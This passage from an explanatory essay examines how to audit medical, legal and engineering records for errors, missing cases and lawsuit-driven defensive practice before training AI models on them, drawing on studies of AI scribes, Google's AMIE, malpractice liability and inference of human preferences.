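Privacy rules and legal privilege keep whole documents out of the records, and the missing documents are not a random sample. Suppose a lawyer advises a client to settle because the client's main witness is unreliable. Attorney-client privilege generally keeps that advice out of court, and a firm that shares it with an outside developer may put that protection at risk. The brief in the same case is public, and it presents the witness as favorably as possible. If 70 of a firm's 100 clients settle on its advice before anyone files a claim, a collection of the firm's court filings covers only the 30 who went to court.

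In medicine, removing identifying details can also remove the facts that explain a decision or reveal a bias. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that its de-identified visit transcripts had less information about patients' demographics, their social circumstances and where the visits took place. An auditor would struggle to learn from them whether physicians spoke differently to poorer patients, or whether an odd habit came from a single clinic.

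Professionals can also withdraw their own work. Berdahl and colleagues started with 12 residents and 240 encounters, but three residents withdrew over privacy concerns after learning that the study was about the accuracy of their notes. Nobody knows whether their notes were worse than the other residents'. The court's terms for Spirit Airlines' files left a similar gap by removing safety and disciplinary records.

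### Notes that AI drafts from recordings

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note for the physician to correct. Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians to rate 356 drafts from a trial in the summer of 2024. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented information in 11.5%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. They rated drafts from their own visits from memory, usually within hours, so they could easily have missed an omission if they had forgotten the same detail.

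Studies disagree on whether AI or human notes are better, apparently because the human notes differ so much. NEJM Clinician describes a study led by the US Veterans Health Administration in which clinicians and 11 AI scribes wrote notes from the same recordings of five simulated visits. The human notes scored higher in all five, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*. By contrast, *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* reports that AI notes at a South African hospital beat physicians' ordinary handwritten notes in 48 of 49 visits and tied in the other. Clinicians working from a recording have nothing else to do, but archives consist mostly of notes written amid other work, as on a busy ward.

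AI drafts may reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less carried-over text in AI-assisted emergency notes, although it didn't check whether the notes were accurate. But AI drafts can't include what nobody says aloud. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University quoted in The Hospitalist, gives the example of an examination finding that a clinician notices but doesn't mention.

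For a developer, the more serious problem is that a model may have written most of the note. In Taylor and colleagues' trial, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a model's draft and left 14.9% of the drafts untouched. The signature on such a note shows that a physician accepted the text, perhaps after a quick look. A model trained on the note as a demonstration mostly learns to imitate the model that drafted it.

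### What Google's AMIE project did with visit transcripts

A transcript contains what the physician and patient said, so it avoids the errors introduced between the visit and the note. Tu and colleagues used transcripts to build the first version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations. They obtained 98,919 transcripts of in-person visits with more than 1,000 American clinicians. They trained a general language model on 89,027 of these, along with exam questions, written answers and summaries of notes, and set the other 9,892 aside for validation.

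They reported that the transcripts of real visits covered too few medical conditions and were full of interruptions, slang, sarcasm and references to things outside the text. For example, a transcript doesn't show which part of the body a doctor means by "Does it hurt here?"

To fill the gaps, Tu and colleagues had AMIE generate 11,686 dialogues in each round of training, covering 5,230 conditions. It wrote a patient's story from web search results, then played both patient and doctor. Another copy of AMIE, with access to the correct diagnosis, criticised the doctor's questions, and the doctor tried again with the same patient. The improved dialogues went into the next round of training. In text consultations with actors, specialists rated the finished system above primary care physicians on 28 of 32 measures. Tu and colleagues list no analysis of a version trained without the real transcripts,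 so we can't tell from this result how much the transcripts helped.

A year later, the project no longer used the transcripts unedited. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) calls them "particularly noisy" and explains that a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrote them for training. The transcripts of follow-up visits didn't include what the doctor would have known from earlier appointments, so Gemini made that up. The results were cleaner, but a rewritten visit with an invented history is no longer evidence of what a physician did.

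By 2026, AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no specifically medical training. Its developers shaped its behaviour through instructions, which they revised using clinicians' feedback and simulated patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 real patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and blinded raters found no significant difference in overall quality between its lists and the physicians'. The physicians' treatment plans were more practical and more cost-effective. However, the physicians had more information than AMIE, because they had met the patients and received AMIE's conversations beforehand.

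AMIE's history weakens the case for using transcripts to teach models medical conversation in general, since a strong general model can now do well without them. Transcripts may still help teach a model what is practical and affordable at a particular clinic, but nobody has tested this with AMIE. The latest version of AMIE also addresses what text leaves out, because it sees and hears the patient over video (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*). In simulated visits, evaluators rated it above both the text version and physicians at drawing out physical signs.

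### How to audit an archive

All these error rates come from medicine. A law firm or engineering office can borrow the method but has to measure its own rates. The audit starts by establishing, for each type of record, who writes it, who reads it, who pays because of it and how a court might use it. The answers suggest where to look for errors first:

| Record | Author | Audience | Payer | Legal use | Check first |
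|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency note | Resident, sometimes from an AI draft | Next clinician | Insurer | Evidence about the care | Examinations unrelated to the complaint |
| Ward-round note | Intern | Ward staff | Insurer or public funder | Evidence about the care | Plans, against the orders that followed |
| Time entry | Lawyer | Client | Client | Evidence in a fee dispute | Hours, against calendars and drafts |
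| Inspection report | Engineer | Owner and permit authority | Owner | Evidence of compliance | Ticked items, against dated photographs |

Auditors then compare a sample of the records with recordings made with consent. They should sample many authors and take only a few records from each. If auditors check one entry in each of 100 unrelated notes and confirm half the entries, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Notes by the same author tend to share the same faults, so they provide less information. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of notes per author and ρ is the correlation between two notes by the same author. If ρ is 0.2, ten notes from each of 10 authors provide as much information as 36 unrelated notes, with a margin of 16 points. Two notes from each of 50 authors provide as much as 83 unrelated notes, with a margin of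 11 points.

Where recording is impossible, auditors can interview the record's author within a day or so and ask what they did, what they decided against and why. Interviews are better at recovering reasons than at catching false entries, because an author may repeat what the note says. Auditors can also compare records with each other, as Grattan and colleagues did, which requires no recordings or interviews and works on old files.

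Developers should use the results to decide how to treat each field separately. A field that often describes work nobody did, such as the routine ear examination, should be removed from the training data. Even if it were kept only as background, it would teach the model that the physician had those findings when making the decision. Copied passages, template text and AI drafts should be labelled so that developers can keep the first copy and leave out the rest or give them less weight. *From Sentiment to Signal* similarly recommends that software for analysing intensive care notes measure how similar successive notes are, then give duplicates less weight or decline to analyse them.

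If the records leave out the experts' reasons, the organisation can ask its experts to add a sentence of explanation to new records, starting with decisions that depart from the usual practice. If whole kinds of cases are missing, such as disputes that settled early, the organisation should list them in the description of the dataset and not rely on the model for those cases until experts have tested it on them.

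## Separating professional norms from defensive practice

Checking records against recordings can show that a physician ordered a scan, but not whether a model should learn to order it. The physician may have ordered it out of fear of a lawsuit, even if the note describes the scan and its result accurately.

### One scan, two possible reasons

*Defensive Medicine* (Katz, 2019) describes an emergency physician who treated a man with back pain and an infected leg in 2004. The man's neurological examination was normal, so the physician prescribed an antibiotic and a painkiller and sent him home. An abscess beside his spinal cord paralysed him, he died nine months later, and the lawsuit settled for $400,000. Six years later, the same physician saw another patient with back pain, a normal examination and infected skin on the leg, and ordered an MRI scan almost entirely out of fear of another lawsuit.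 The scan showed an abscess, and the patient did well after surgery.

The scan was defensive but also good for the patient, so a developer has to judge the action separately from the physician's motive. One lucky scan doesn't show that scanning every such patient is worthwhile, and Katz writes that only "the most defensive (or brilliant) diagnostician" would have scanned the first man. The motive still matters for training, because fear is a reason to doubt that the expert did the right thing.

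Defensive motives are also usually mixed with others. Katz cites an estimate that 2.9% of inpatient costs are purely defensive and another 10.1% partly so. By that estimate, more than three-quarters of the spending with any defensive motive also had another reason, so labelling each order either "norm" or "defence" would misdescribe most of the orders that had a defensive motive.

Defensive practice can also mean doing less. Katz separates *assurance behaviour*, such as extra tests and admissions, from *avoidance behaviour*, such as refusing patients or operations that might lead to a lawsuit. Extra tests fill the records with examples of doubtful value for training a model, but avoidance leaves gaps, because a surgeon who refuses a risky operation writes no operation note.

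### Why the same records fit different motives

A simple model of the physician's choice shows why more records don't help. Suppose a physician deciding whether to scan a head injury weighs the benefit to the patient, B, against the cost of the scan, and also counts the protection from blame, P:

score = w × B + v × P − 3

Here w and v are the weights the physician puts on benefit and protection, and 3 is the cost. The probability of a scan is sigmoid(score), the same function that links scores to choices in the Bradley-Terry formula.

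Suppose that the injuries most worth finding are also the most likely to end in court, so that P is always twice B. Physician 1 cares mostly about the patient (w = 3, v = 1), while Physician 2 cares mostly about blame (w = 1, v = 2).

| Case | B | P | Physician 1 scans | Physician 2 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light bump, patient can sue | 0.4 | 0.8 | 27% | 27% |
| Hard fall, patient can sue | 1 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
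| Light bump, patient cannot sue | 0.4 | 0 | 14% | 7% |
| Hard fall, patient cannot sue | 1 | 0 | 50% | 12% |

As long as patients can sue, the two physicians scan at the same rate in every case. Replacing P with 2B turns the score into (w + 2v) × B − 3, and w + 2v is 5 for both physicians. Any other weights for which w + 2v = 5 fit the records equally well, however many scans the archive holds. The physicians behave differently only when the protection disappears and the benefit remains.

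In real archives, benefit (B) and protection (P) sometimes diverge, for instance when a patient with a trivial injury threatens to call a lawyer. An auditor could then estimate the weights, but would first have to work out B and P for each case, because the records list neither.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The example assumes that physicians choose sensibly, given what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and reach a much stronger result. They describe a person by a *reward* and a *planner*. The reward R gives the value that the person places on each action in each situation. The planner p is the procedure that turns this reward into behaviour, including all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour π and looks for a planner and reward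 such that p(R) = π.

For any behaviour π and any reward, some planner (a rule for turning rewards into behaviour) produces π from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Even someone who could predict a physician's every action could therefore infer nothing about what the physician valued without an assumption about how the physician reasons.

An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they find that absurd explanations are among the shortest:

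- The physician values nothing and orders scans by rote.
- The physician values ordering exactly these scans for their own sake, and plans perfectly.
- The physician hates ordering exactly these scans, and always picks the most hated option.

Each program needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also gives a new explanation of about the same length. The same records would fit a physician who wants patients to recover and usually chooses well, or one who wants them to suffer and usually chooses badly.

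Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal arguments about how complicated human biases are. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because program length depends on the language. Despite these caveats, simplicity still fails as a test of motive, because the sign reversal works for an explanation of any length.

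In medicine, defensive practice can come from either the reward or the planner. A physician may want protection from lawsuits, which is part of the reward. Another may want only a sensible amount of protection but greatly overestimate the risk of being sued, which is an error in the planner. Katz reports that physicians' fears often exceed their real risk and are only loosely related to it. In the five American states with the highest malpractice risk, 68% of physicians reported practising defensively, compared with 64% in the five with the lowest.

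Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning what people value requires *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable, and that observation alone can't supply them. Later work has explored how weak these assumptions can be. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from the behaviour of simulated agents instead of assuming a particular bias. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the method required an approximate planner, which lost more accuracy than the learning gained. They recommended a middle course that builds in some knowledge of human biases, which accommodates the theorem but doesn't overturn it.

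The theorem also applies to comparisons between patients who can sue and patients who can't, since these only add observations of behaviour. Such a comparison reveals a defensive motive only if physicians care equally about the health of both groups. This assumption is usually reasonable, but an auditor should write it down because the rest of the analysis depends on it.

### What happened when patients could not sue

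The American military's health system allows an unusually good comparison because active-duty patients treated at military hospitals couldn't sue over negligent care, while everyone else in the system could. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares the two groups.

| Patient | Treated at a military hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
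| Dependant or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Comparing only active-duty patients across the two kinds of hospital would mix the effect of immunity with every other difference between the hospitals. Subtracting the difference in the second row removes the effect of those other differences. For example, if care at military hospitals were 9% cheaper for active-duty patients and 4% cheaper for dependants, the estimated effect of immunity would be the remaining 5 percentage points.

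Patients may also choose their hospital for reasons connected to their health. To address this, Frakes and Gruber looked at what happened when base hospitals closed and patients had to go elsewhere. They list 15 closures, and their data cover about 2.45 million hospital stays from 2003 to 2013. After a closure, treatment of active-duty patients became about 3% to 4% more intensive relative to that of other patients.

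Frakes and Gruber's main estimate is that immunity from lawsuits reduces inpatient spending by 5%, though they call the evidence "suggestive". Most of the difference arose during diagnosis. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients when they compared deaths, unplanned readmissions and other measures of quality.

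Liability is supposed to make physicians careful, so less testing under immunity could mean that they were skipping tests patients needed. The lack of visible harm makes defensive practice the better explanation for most of the difference. Some harm could still have gone undetected, because deaths were rare in this population (0.47% of patients within 90 days) and missed diagnoses that cause pain or delay may never appear as a death or readmission.

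The 5% also doesn't necessarily apply to other hospitals. Among conditions that couldn't wait, such as emergencies, Frakes and Gruber's estimates ran from about 2% to 4%. When they added children and people over 60, the estimates ran from about 4% to 13%, but adding children makes the groups less alike because no child is on active duty. Military physicians are more likely than others to earn a salary, and active-duty patients are healthier than the public. Physicians who treat both groups may also treat patients who can't sue the way they treat patients who can, which would hide part of the effect.

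The 22% means that about 22 of every 100 tests given to patients who could sue would not have happened under immunity, but it doesn't show which ones. Deleting 22 of every 100 tests at random from the training data would remove mostly useful tests and leave most of the defensive ones.

### Why childbirth rules out a single discount

Frakes and Gruber also studied childbirth in the same health system and found the opposite effect there, with immunity increasing the use of caesareans. A developer who assumed that liability always leads to extra care, and so trained the model to do slightly less of everything, would be adjusting for liability in the wrong direction on caesareans.

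One possible reason is that a caesarean may protect an obstetrician from the accusation of having waited too long, but it is also major surgery that can itself lead to a lawsuit. The balance could differ between hospitals. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine* (Nahed, Babu and colleagues, 2012) cites hospital data that point the opposite way from the military result. In states where malpractice insurance cost more than $100,000, the odds of a caesarean were 17% higher than in states where it cost less than $50,000.

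The military comparison is the stronger design, because states with expensive insurance may differ from others in many ways. One possible difference is the quality of care. As *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?* explains, poor care can lead to more claims, which push up premiums and prompt changes in the law. Still, the conflicting results are a good reason to estimate the effect of liability separately for each kind of decision, and to expect it to be positive for some and negative for others.

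### Admissions for fainting

Most patients who faint and have no other serious problem can go home from the emergency department, and most guidelines recommend that they do. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* (Quinn, Chung and colleagues, 2020) covers 234,750 such visits between 2008 and 2017. Physicians admitted 18.8% of these patients. Within a given state, each additional paid malpractice claim per 100,000 people was associated with an increase of 6.7 percentage points in the admission rate (95% confidence interval 4.65 to 8.75).

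This case is more useful than a general count of tests because the profession has already said in its guidelines that these patients usually don't need to be admitted. A rise in admissions as claims increase therefore looks more like defensive practice than extra diligence.

Quinn and colleagues also checked appendicitis, where physicians have little discretion about admission. They found no association with claims, as expected, but had only 2,029 patients. The confidence interval runs from −6.61 to 6.79 points, so it includes an effect as large as the one for fainting. The check is too imprecise to rule out another cause that affected both conditions.

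Admissions for fainting fell over the decade as experts published new guidance, and the published model lists no adjustment for the year. If paid claims were falling in the same years for unrelated reasons, the two trends would look connected. The insurance data also lacked electrocardiogram results, so some of the "lower-risk" patients may have had good reasons to be admitted. The study supports a link between liability and admissions, but its estimate of the effect, 6.7 points, is shaky.

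### What physicians say about themselves

Asking physicians about their motives seems more direct than comparing groups of patients. Nahed and colleagues surveyed 3,344 American neurosurgeons, and 1,028 (31%) replied. Among respondents, 72% said they ordered imaging solely to reduce the risk of a lawsuit, 67% said the same of laboratory tests, and 40% said the same of prescriptions. Over two-thirds agreed that they saw every patient as a potential lawsuit.

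Surgeons who worry about lawsuits were probably more likely to answer, and the survey stated its purpose. But the surgeons who said they ordered defensive scans made up 22% of everyone who received the survey, including those who didn't answer, so it is decent evidence that defensive imaging is common among neurosurgeons. We can learn little from it about how many scans are defensive, because a surgeon who ordered one such scan a year could truthfully give the same answer as one who ordered one a day.

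The survey's most useful result for an auditor may be that 45% of respondents had eliminated high-risk procedures from their practice because of concerns about liability. Those surgeons' records will contain few examples of the procedures, and a model trained on them could learn that patients who need such procedures always go elsewhere.

Katz found that 57% of studies of defensive medicine relied on surveys, while only 9% used primary statistical analysis. An organisation that cites this literature to justify removing a practice from its training data should check which kind of study it is citing.

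### How defence hardens into custom

A defensive habit is easiest to recognise while it is unusual. Once most of the profession has adopted it, new physicians learn it in training without any thought of lawsuits, so interviewing them wouldn't uncover a defensive motive even if they answered honestly.

The law can speed up the process by which defensive practice becomes the norm. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, describes a loop that starts when the law bases its standard of care on what physicians usually do. Suppose physicians normally scan when the risk of a brain bleed is at least 10%. Cautious physicians scan at 5% to avoid liability. Once most of their colleagues follow, 5% becomes the normal threshold, a physician who waits for 10% looks negligent, and the cautious ones move to 2.5%. This can happen without anyone finding that scanning at lower risk helps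 patients.

Nahed and colleagues think something like this has happened with MRI scans for back pain, which physicians once ordered only after a careful history and examination. But their survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show a habit turning into a standard.

The evidence is better for one part of the loop, the law's effect on practice. Many American states once had a *locality rule*, which judged physicians against the practices of other local physicians, and later switched to a national standard. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) found that the switch reduced the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests by 30% to 50%. A state that had performed a procedure 20% more often than the country as a whole would then have performed it only 10% to 14% more often. *Do Physicians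 Respond to Liability Standards?* (2015) found the same convergence in local surgery rates, especially in rural counties.

Given these results, a rural hospital's records from before such a change may reflect what local courts expected at the time, and the same physicians might have treated the same patients differently a few years later.

### When common practice is not good enough

Courts have long had to decide whether following common practice is a sufficient defence, and their answers help with a similar question about training data. In the best-known American case, two tugs towing coal barges along the New Jersey coast in March 1928 each lost a barge in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed a forecast that would have sent them to shelter. Only one line of coastal tugs routinely supplied receivers. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs liable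 anyway, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment. In his view, common practice was evidence of what was prudent but could not define it.

For most of the twentieth century, legal scholars agreed that physicians had a special exemption that let their customary practice set their own standard of care. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, gives the two usual reasons: lay jurors shouldn't second-guess the profession, and physicians can be trusted to put patients before profit. As late as 2017, Wisconsin's supreme court affirmed a decision that customary care needn't be scientifically tested or proven effective.

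In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law influence American courts, approved a different standard. It defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar medical providers would regard as competent in similar circumstances. Customary practice still counts as evidence, but a jury may find that it falls short. The abstract reproduced in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) warns that states may adopt the standard at different times, and that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice. Most archives also predate the change.

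Peters, who advised the drafters and strongly supports the new standard, argues that custom had protected bad medicine. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict blood sugar control reduces diabetes complications, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of tests each year. In training data drawn from those patients' records, three of every four examples would have shown too little testing. University physicians also told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" with discredited methods than to depart from them. Defensive practice can therefore include keeping an obsolete treatment as well as ordering an unnecessary scan.

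Peters also quotes the physician David Eddy, who warned that setting the standard of care by measuring what practitioners do risks establishing an inappropriate practice. Imitation training follows almost exactly this procedure.

Common practice still has some value as evidence. Hand accepted that in most cases reasonable prudence is the same as common prudence. A developer can presume that what most professionals do is acceptable unless there is evidence against a particular practice. The new legal standard also suggests that it is better to ask experts "would you regard a colleague who didn't do this as competent?" than "do you usually do this?" The answer sets a minimum, though, and an organisation may want its model to do better.

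### Oversized beams in engineering

Engineers can protect themselves by making a structure stronger than necessary. Extra steel, unlike a physician's fear, is easy to measure. In *Utilization of Structural Steel in Buildings* (2014), Moynihan and Allwood examined 23 steel-framed building designs from leading British engineering firms. They calculated each beam's *utilisation*, the share of its capacity that the design requires. The average across more than 10,000 beams was below 50%.

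Moynihan and Allwood attribute this apparent defensive design mainly to *rationalisation*, which means using the same few beam sizes throughout a building to save labour. Suppose four beams need capacities of 30, 40, 50 and 80 units. If the engineer gives all four the 80-unit beam, their utilisations are 38%, 50%, 63% and 100%, an average of about 63%. The builder orders a single size and can't put a weak beam in the wrong place. The owner pays for more steel but less labour, and the engineer hasn't oversized the beams out of fear.

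An oversized beam can have other innocent explanations. Manufacturers sell beams in fixed sizes, so an engineer often has to round up. A long floor beam may be strong enough but bounce when people walk on it, and making it stiffer also makes it stronger. An owner may want to put heavy equipment on the floor later. The drawing seldom records which reason applied.

Low utilisation shows that a beam has spare material, but an auditor needs other evidence to tell whether the firm added it defensively. One approach is to compare similar beams that the same firm designed under contracts with different amounts of liability. If the firm uses heavier beams only where it carries more liability, and neither the owner's requirements nor labour costs explain the difference, defensive practice is a plausible reason. Without such a comparison, removing oversized beams from the training data could teach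 a model to save steel by designing buildings that are harder to construct.

Even when fear plays a part, engineers may face different legal pressure than physicians do. Peters cites an Arizona decision that let physicians, but not automotive engineers, set their own standard of care, because the court trusted physicians to put public protection ahead of profit. Engineers in that position can't use common practice to excuse a design that turns out to be unsafe, so they have less reason to copy each other and perhaps more reason to add a safety margin.

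### Defensive drafting in law

There is much less evidence on defensive drafting by lawyers than on defensive medicine. Lawyers clearly have a motive to draft defensively, but we can't tell from that how many of the warnings in their letters, or clauses in their contracts, exist mainly to protect the lawyer.

Defensive practice is hard to measure in law because the same words often protect both the lawyer and the client. A letter may state that the advice depends on the accounts that the client supplied. This makes it harder to blame the lawyer if the accounts are wrong, but it also tells the client something true and useful. A contract clause about an unlikely event may look excessive for twenty years and then save the client a large sum. Legal work also has no equivalent of the 90-day death rate in medicine, so a researcher who found that lawyers wrote shorter letters when they faced less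 liability would struggle to show that clients were no worse off.

The conditions for Gibson's loop exist in law. According to Peters, the American Law Institute's restatement on lawyers defines the ordinary standard of care as normal professional practice, rather than treating that practice merely as evidence of the standard. If most lawyers add a particular warning, leaving it out becomes riskier for the rest. The rule alone doesn't show whether this has made legal documents longer.

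With a client's permission, a law firm could use its own files to compare in-house and outside advice on the same questions. In-house lawyers usually have less reason than outside lawyers to fear a malpractice claim from the company they advise, so extra qualifications in the outside advice would be some evidence of defensive practice. But in-house lawyers also know the business better and may need fewer qualifications for that reason, so the comparison should concentrate on points of law where both had the same facts. Until such studies exist, developers should leave doubtful clauses unlabelled rather than call them defensive just because they are long.

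### How to label records by exposure to liability

A record's label must be based on the circumstances in which the professional wrote it. The first step in the procedure below is to document those circumstances, and conclusions about motive are drawn only where a comparison supports them.

1. Record the exposure. For each decision, note the date, the jurisdiction, who could have sued, who would have paid, and whether the law judged the professional by local custom, national custom or reasonable care. A single patient's chart can contain decisions made under different rules, for example after a transfer from a military to a civilian hospital.

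2. Look for a change or boundary that altered exposure without altering the work. A rule about who can sue is better than a difference in insurance premiums. A cap on damages may reveal little, because it reduces the penalty without changing the care that the law demands. Frakes and Jena suggest that this is one reason why studies of such reforms have found limited effects.

3. Compare similar cases on either side, separately for each kind of decision. Differences in the experts' skill can imitate an effect of liability, so compare cases handled by the same professionals where possible. Add a decision that leaves little room for discretion as a control, and make sure it has enough cases to detect a real difference.

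4. Check that the archive is large enough. Suppose half of the patients who can sue receive a certain test. In a simple comparison of two groups, an 80% chance of detecting a 22% reduction, to 39%, takes about 320 patients in each group. Detecting a 5% reduction, to 47.5%, takes about 6,300. These figures assume independent cases, so an archive with many records from each physician needs more.

5. Compare outcomes and consult the profession's written standards before assigning a label. A practice that liability encourages may still be a norm, as when fear of a lawsuit makes a surgeon count the instruments.

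| What the comparison finds | Outcomes and written standards | Label | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common when the professional can be sued | No visible benefit, and standards advise against it | Probably defensive | Keep as context, but don't train the model to reproduce the action |
| More common when the professional can be sued | Better outcomes, or standards require it | Norm that liability helps enforce | Train on it |
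| Less common when the professional can be sued | Standards support it | Possible avoidance | Seek more demonstrations from settings with low exposure |
| No difference, in a comparison large enough to find one | Any | No sign of defence | Check for local error before training |
| No usable comparison | Any | Unknown | Ask experts whether a competent colleague could have acted otherwise |

Many organisations will have to put most of their records in the last row, because all their work took place under one set of rules. They can borrow findings from elsewhere about a specific decision, such as whether to admit a low-risk patient who has fainted, if their patients and laws are similar. They shouldn't borrow a general percentage. Where neither approach works, the exposure fields are still worth keeping, since a later change in the law may provide the missing comparison. They also help evaluators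 design cases to test whether the trained model recommends more care when a case mentions a possible lawsuit.

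## Finding local habits and errors in the records

A practice unrelated to liability can still be wrong. Professionals misjudge risks and reuse outdated templates. Usually nobody marks the result as a mistake, but an auditor can find many of these errors by comparing how different experts handle similar cases.

### Radiologists with the same mix of patients

One radiologist may diagnose pneumonia more often than another because their patients are sicker. Some hospitals give each X-ray to whichever radiologist is free, which largely removes this explanation. Over thousands of X-rays, radiologists on the same rota get about the same mix of patients, so any lasting difference in their diagnosis rates comes from the radiologists.

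Suppose three radiologists each read X-rays from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. If their diagnoses differ, the difference may come from their skill or from their threshold, meaning how sure they want to be before they diagnose.

| Radiologist | Diagnoses | Correct diagnoses | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 95 | 15 | 5 |
| B, as skilled as A but with a lower threshold | 140 | 98 | 42 | 2 |
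| C, less skilled | 140 | 85 | 55 | 15 |

B and C look the same in an archive that holds only diagnoses, but they differ in missed cases. A lower threshold alone should reduce missed cases, as it does for B. C diagnoses more patients than A and also misses more cases, which a lower threshold can't explain.

Hospitals learn about many missed cases because the patients come back, but they rarely learn which diagnosed patients were healthy. This is an example of selective labels. If A and C see similar patients, an auditor can still work out the difference in their false alarms. C made 30 more diagnoses than A but 10 fewer correct ones, so C must have raised 40 more false alarms.

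Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, applied this reasoning to chest X-rays at American veterans' hospitals. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Radiologists who diagnosed more cases also tended to miss more cases. Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses.

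They also conclude that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. If so, a radiologist who often can't tell which patients have the disease is right to diagnose it more readily. If a developer deleted some of C's diagnoses to bring C's diagnosis rate down to A's, the remaining records would show even more missed cases. Giving all of C's readings less weight is safer.

### Too many heart tests and too few

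Comparing experts can't reveal a mistake they all make. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) looked for such mistakes by checking what happened to patients after 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. A physician who suspects a blocked heart artery can order a stress test or pass an instrument into the arteries to look. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a program to predict, from the information the hospital had when a patient arrived, whether a test would lead to treatment. They then examined patients whose records they had not used for training.

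The tests cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which is below the common $150,000 limit for good value, but about 62% of them exceeded that limit. The cost per year of life saved was about $1.35 million in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk and $46,017 in the fifth with the highest.

The same physicians also left many high-risk patients untested, testing only 38.3% of those in the highest-risk fifth. This alone doesn't show a mistake, because physicians have information that the program lacks. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had one.

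They therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Under widely used rules, physicians should consider testing when that risk reaches 2%. Physicians may have thought some of these patients were too frail for treatment, but they normally order at least an electrocardiogram when they suspect a heart problem. Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an electrocardiogram, the rate was still 4.3%.

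Testing was more common on some emergency shifts than on others, which provided a further check. High-risk patients who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year, while patients in general did no better. That effect looks too large. In one comparison, testing of high-risk patients rose only from 16.8% on the lowest-testing shifts to 19.9% on the highest, so about four in five of the extra tests would have had to prevent a death. Another estimate suggests a larger difference in testing between shifts, but teams that tested more may also have given better care in other ways. The evidence that physicians overlooked these patients is stronger than the estimate of how many lives more testing would save.

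Payment per test or fear of lawsuits could explain the unnecessary tests, but not why the same department overlooked high-risk patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute both problems to errors of judgment. The formula that best predicted whom physicians tested used 49 variables, and the one that best predicted who needed treatment used 224. Physicians also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

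The same pattern appeared in 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients across the country, although those records contain less clinical detail. An auditor comparing this hospital with its neighbours would probably have found nothing unusual.

### A clause that lawyers copied without understanding

A contract clause can be faulty for decades before an event reveals the fault. For over a century, governments have sold bonds under contracts with a *pari passu* clause (Latin for "on equal footing"), in which they promise that the bonds rank equally with their other debts. Lawyers copied the clause from one contract to the next, and several versions developed. One version has only the words "rank equally", and another adds "in right of payment".

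Argentina's version, reproduced in Credit Slips' *Argentina’s (not so) unusual pari passu clause* (2012), promised equal rank for the country's "payment obligations". After Argentina defaulted, most creditors accepted reduced payments, but some held out for the full amount. In December 2011 a federal court in New York ruled that Argentina couldn't pay the creditors who had settled unless it also paid the holdouts. An appeals court agreed, and Argentina eventually paid the holdouts billions of dollars.

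Most of the market thought the courts had misread the clause, and lawyers could have fixed it by changing a few lines. *Variation in Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) followed 691 bond offerings by 90 governments from June 2011 to December 2016. Only three governments replaced the "payment" wording with the older version before October 2014. Meanwhile, governments issued trillions of dollars in bonds with the uncorrected clause, according to *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, also by Choi, Gulati and Scott.

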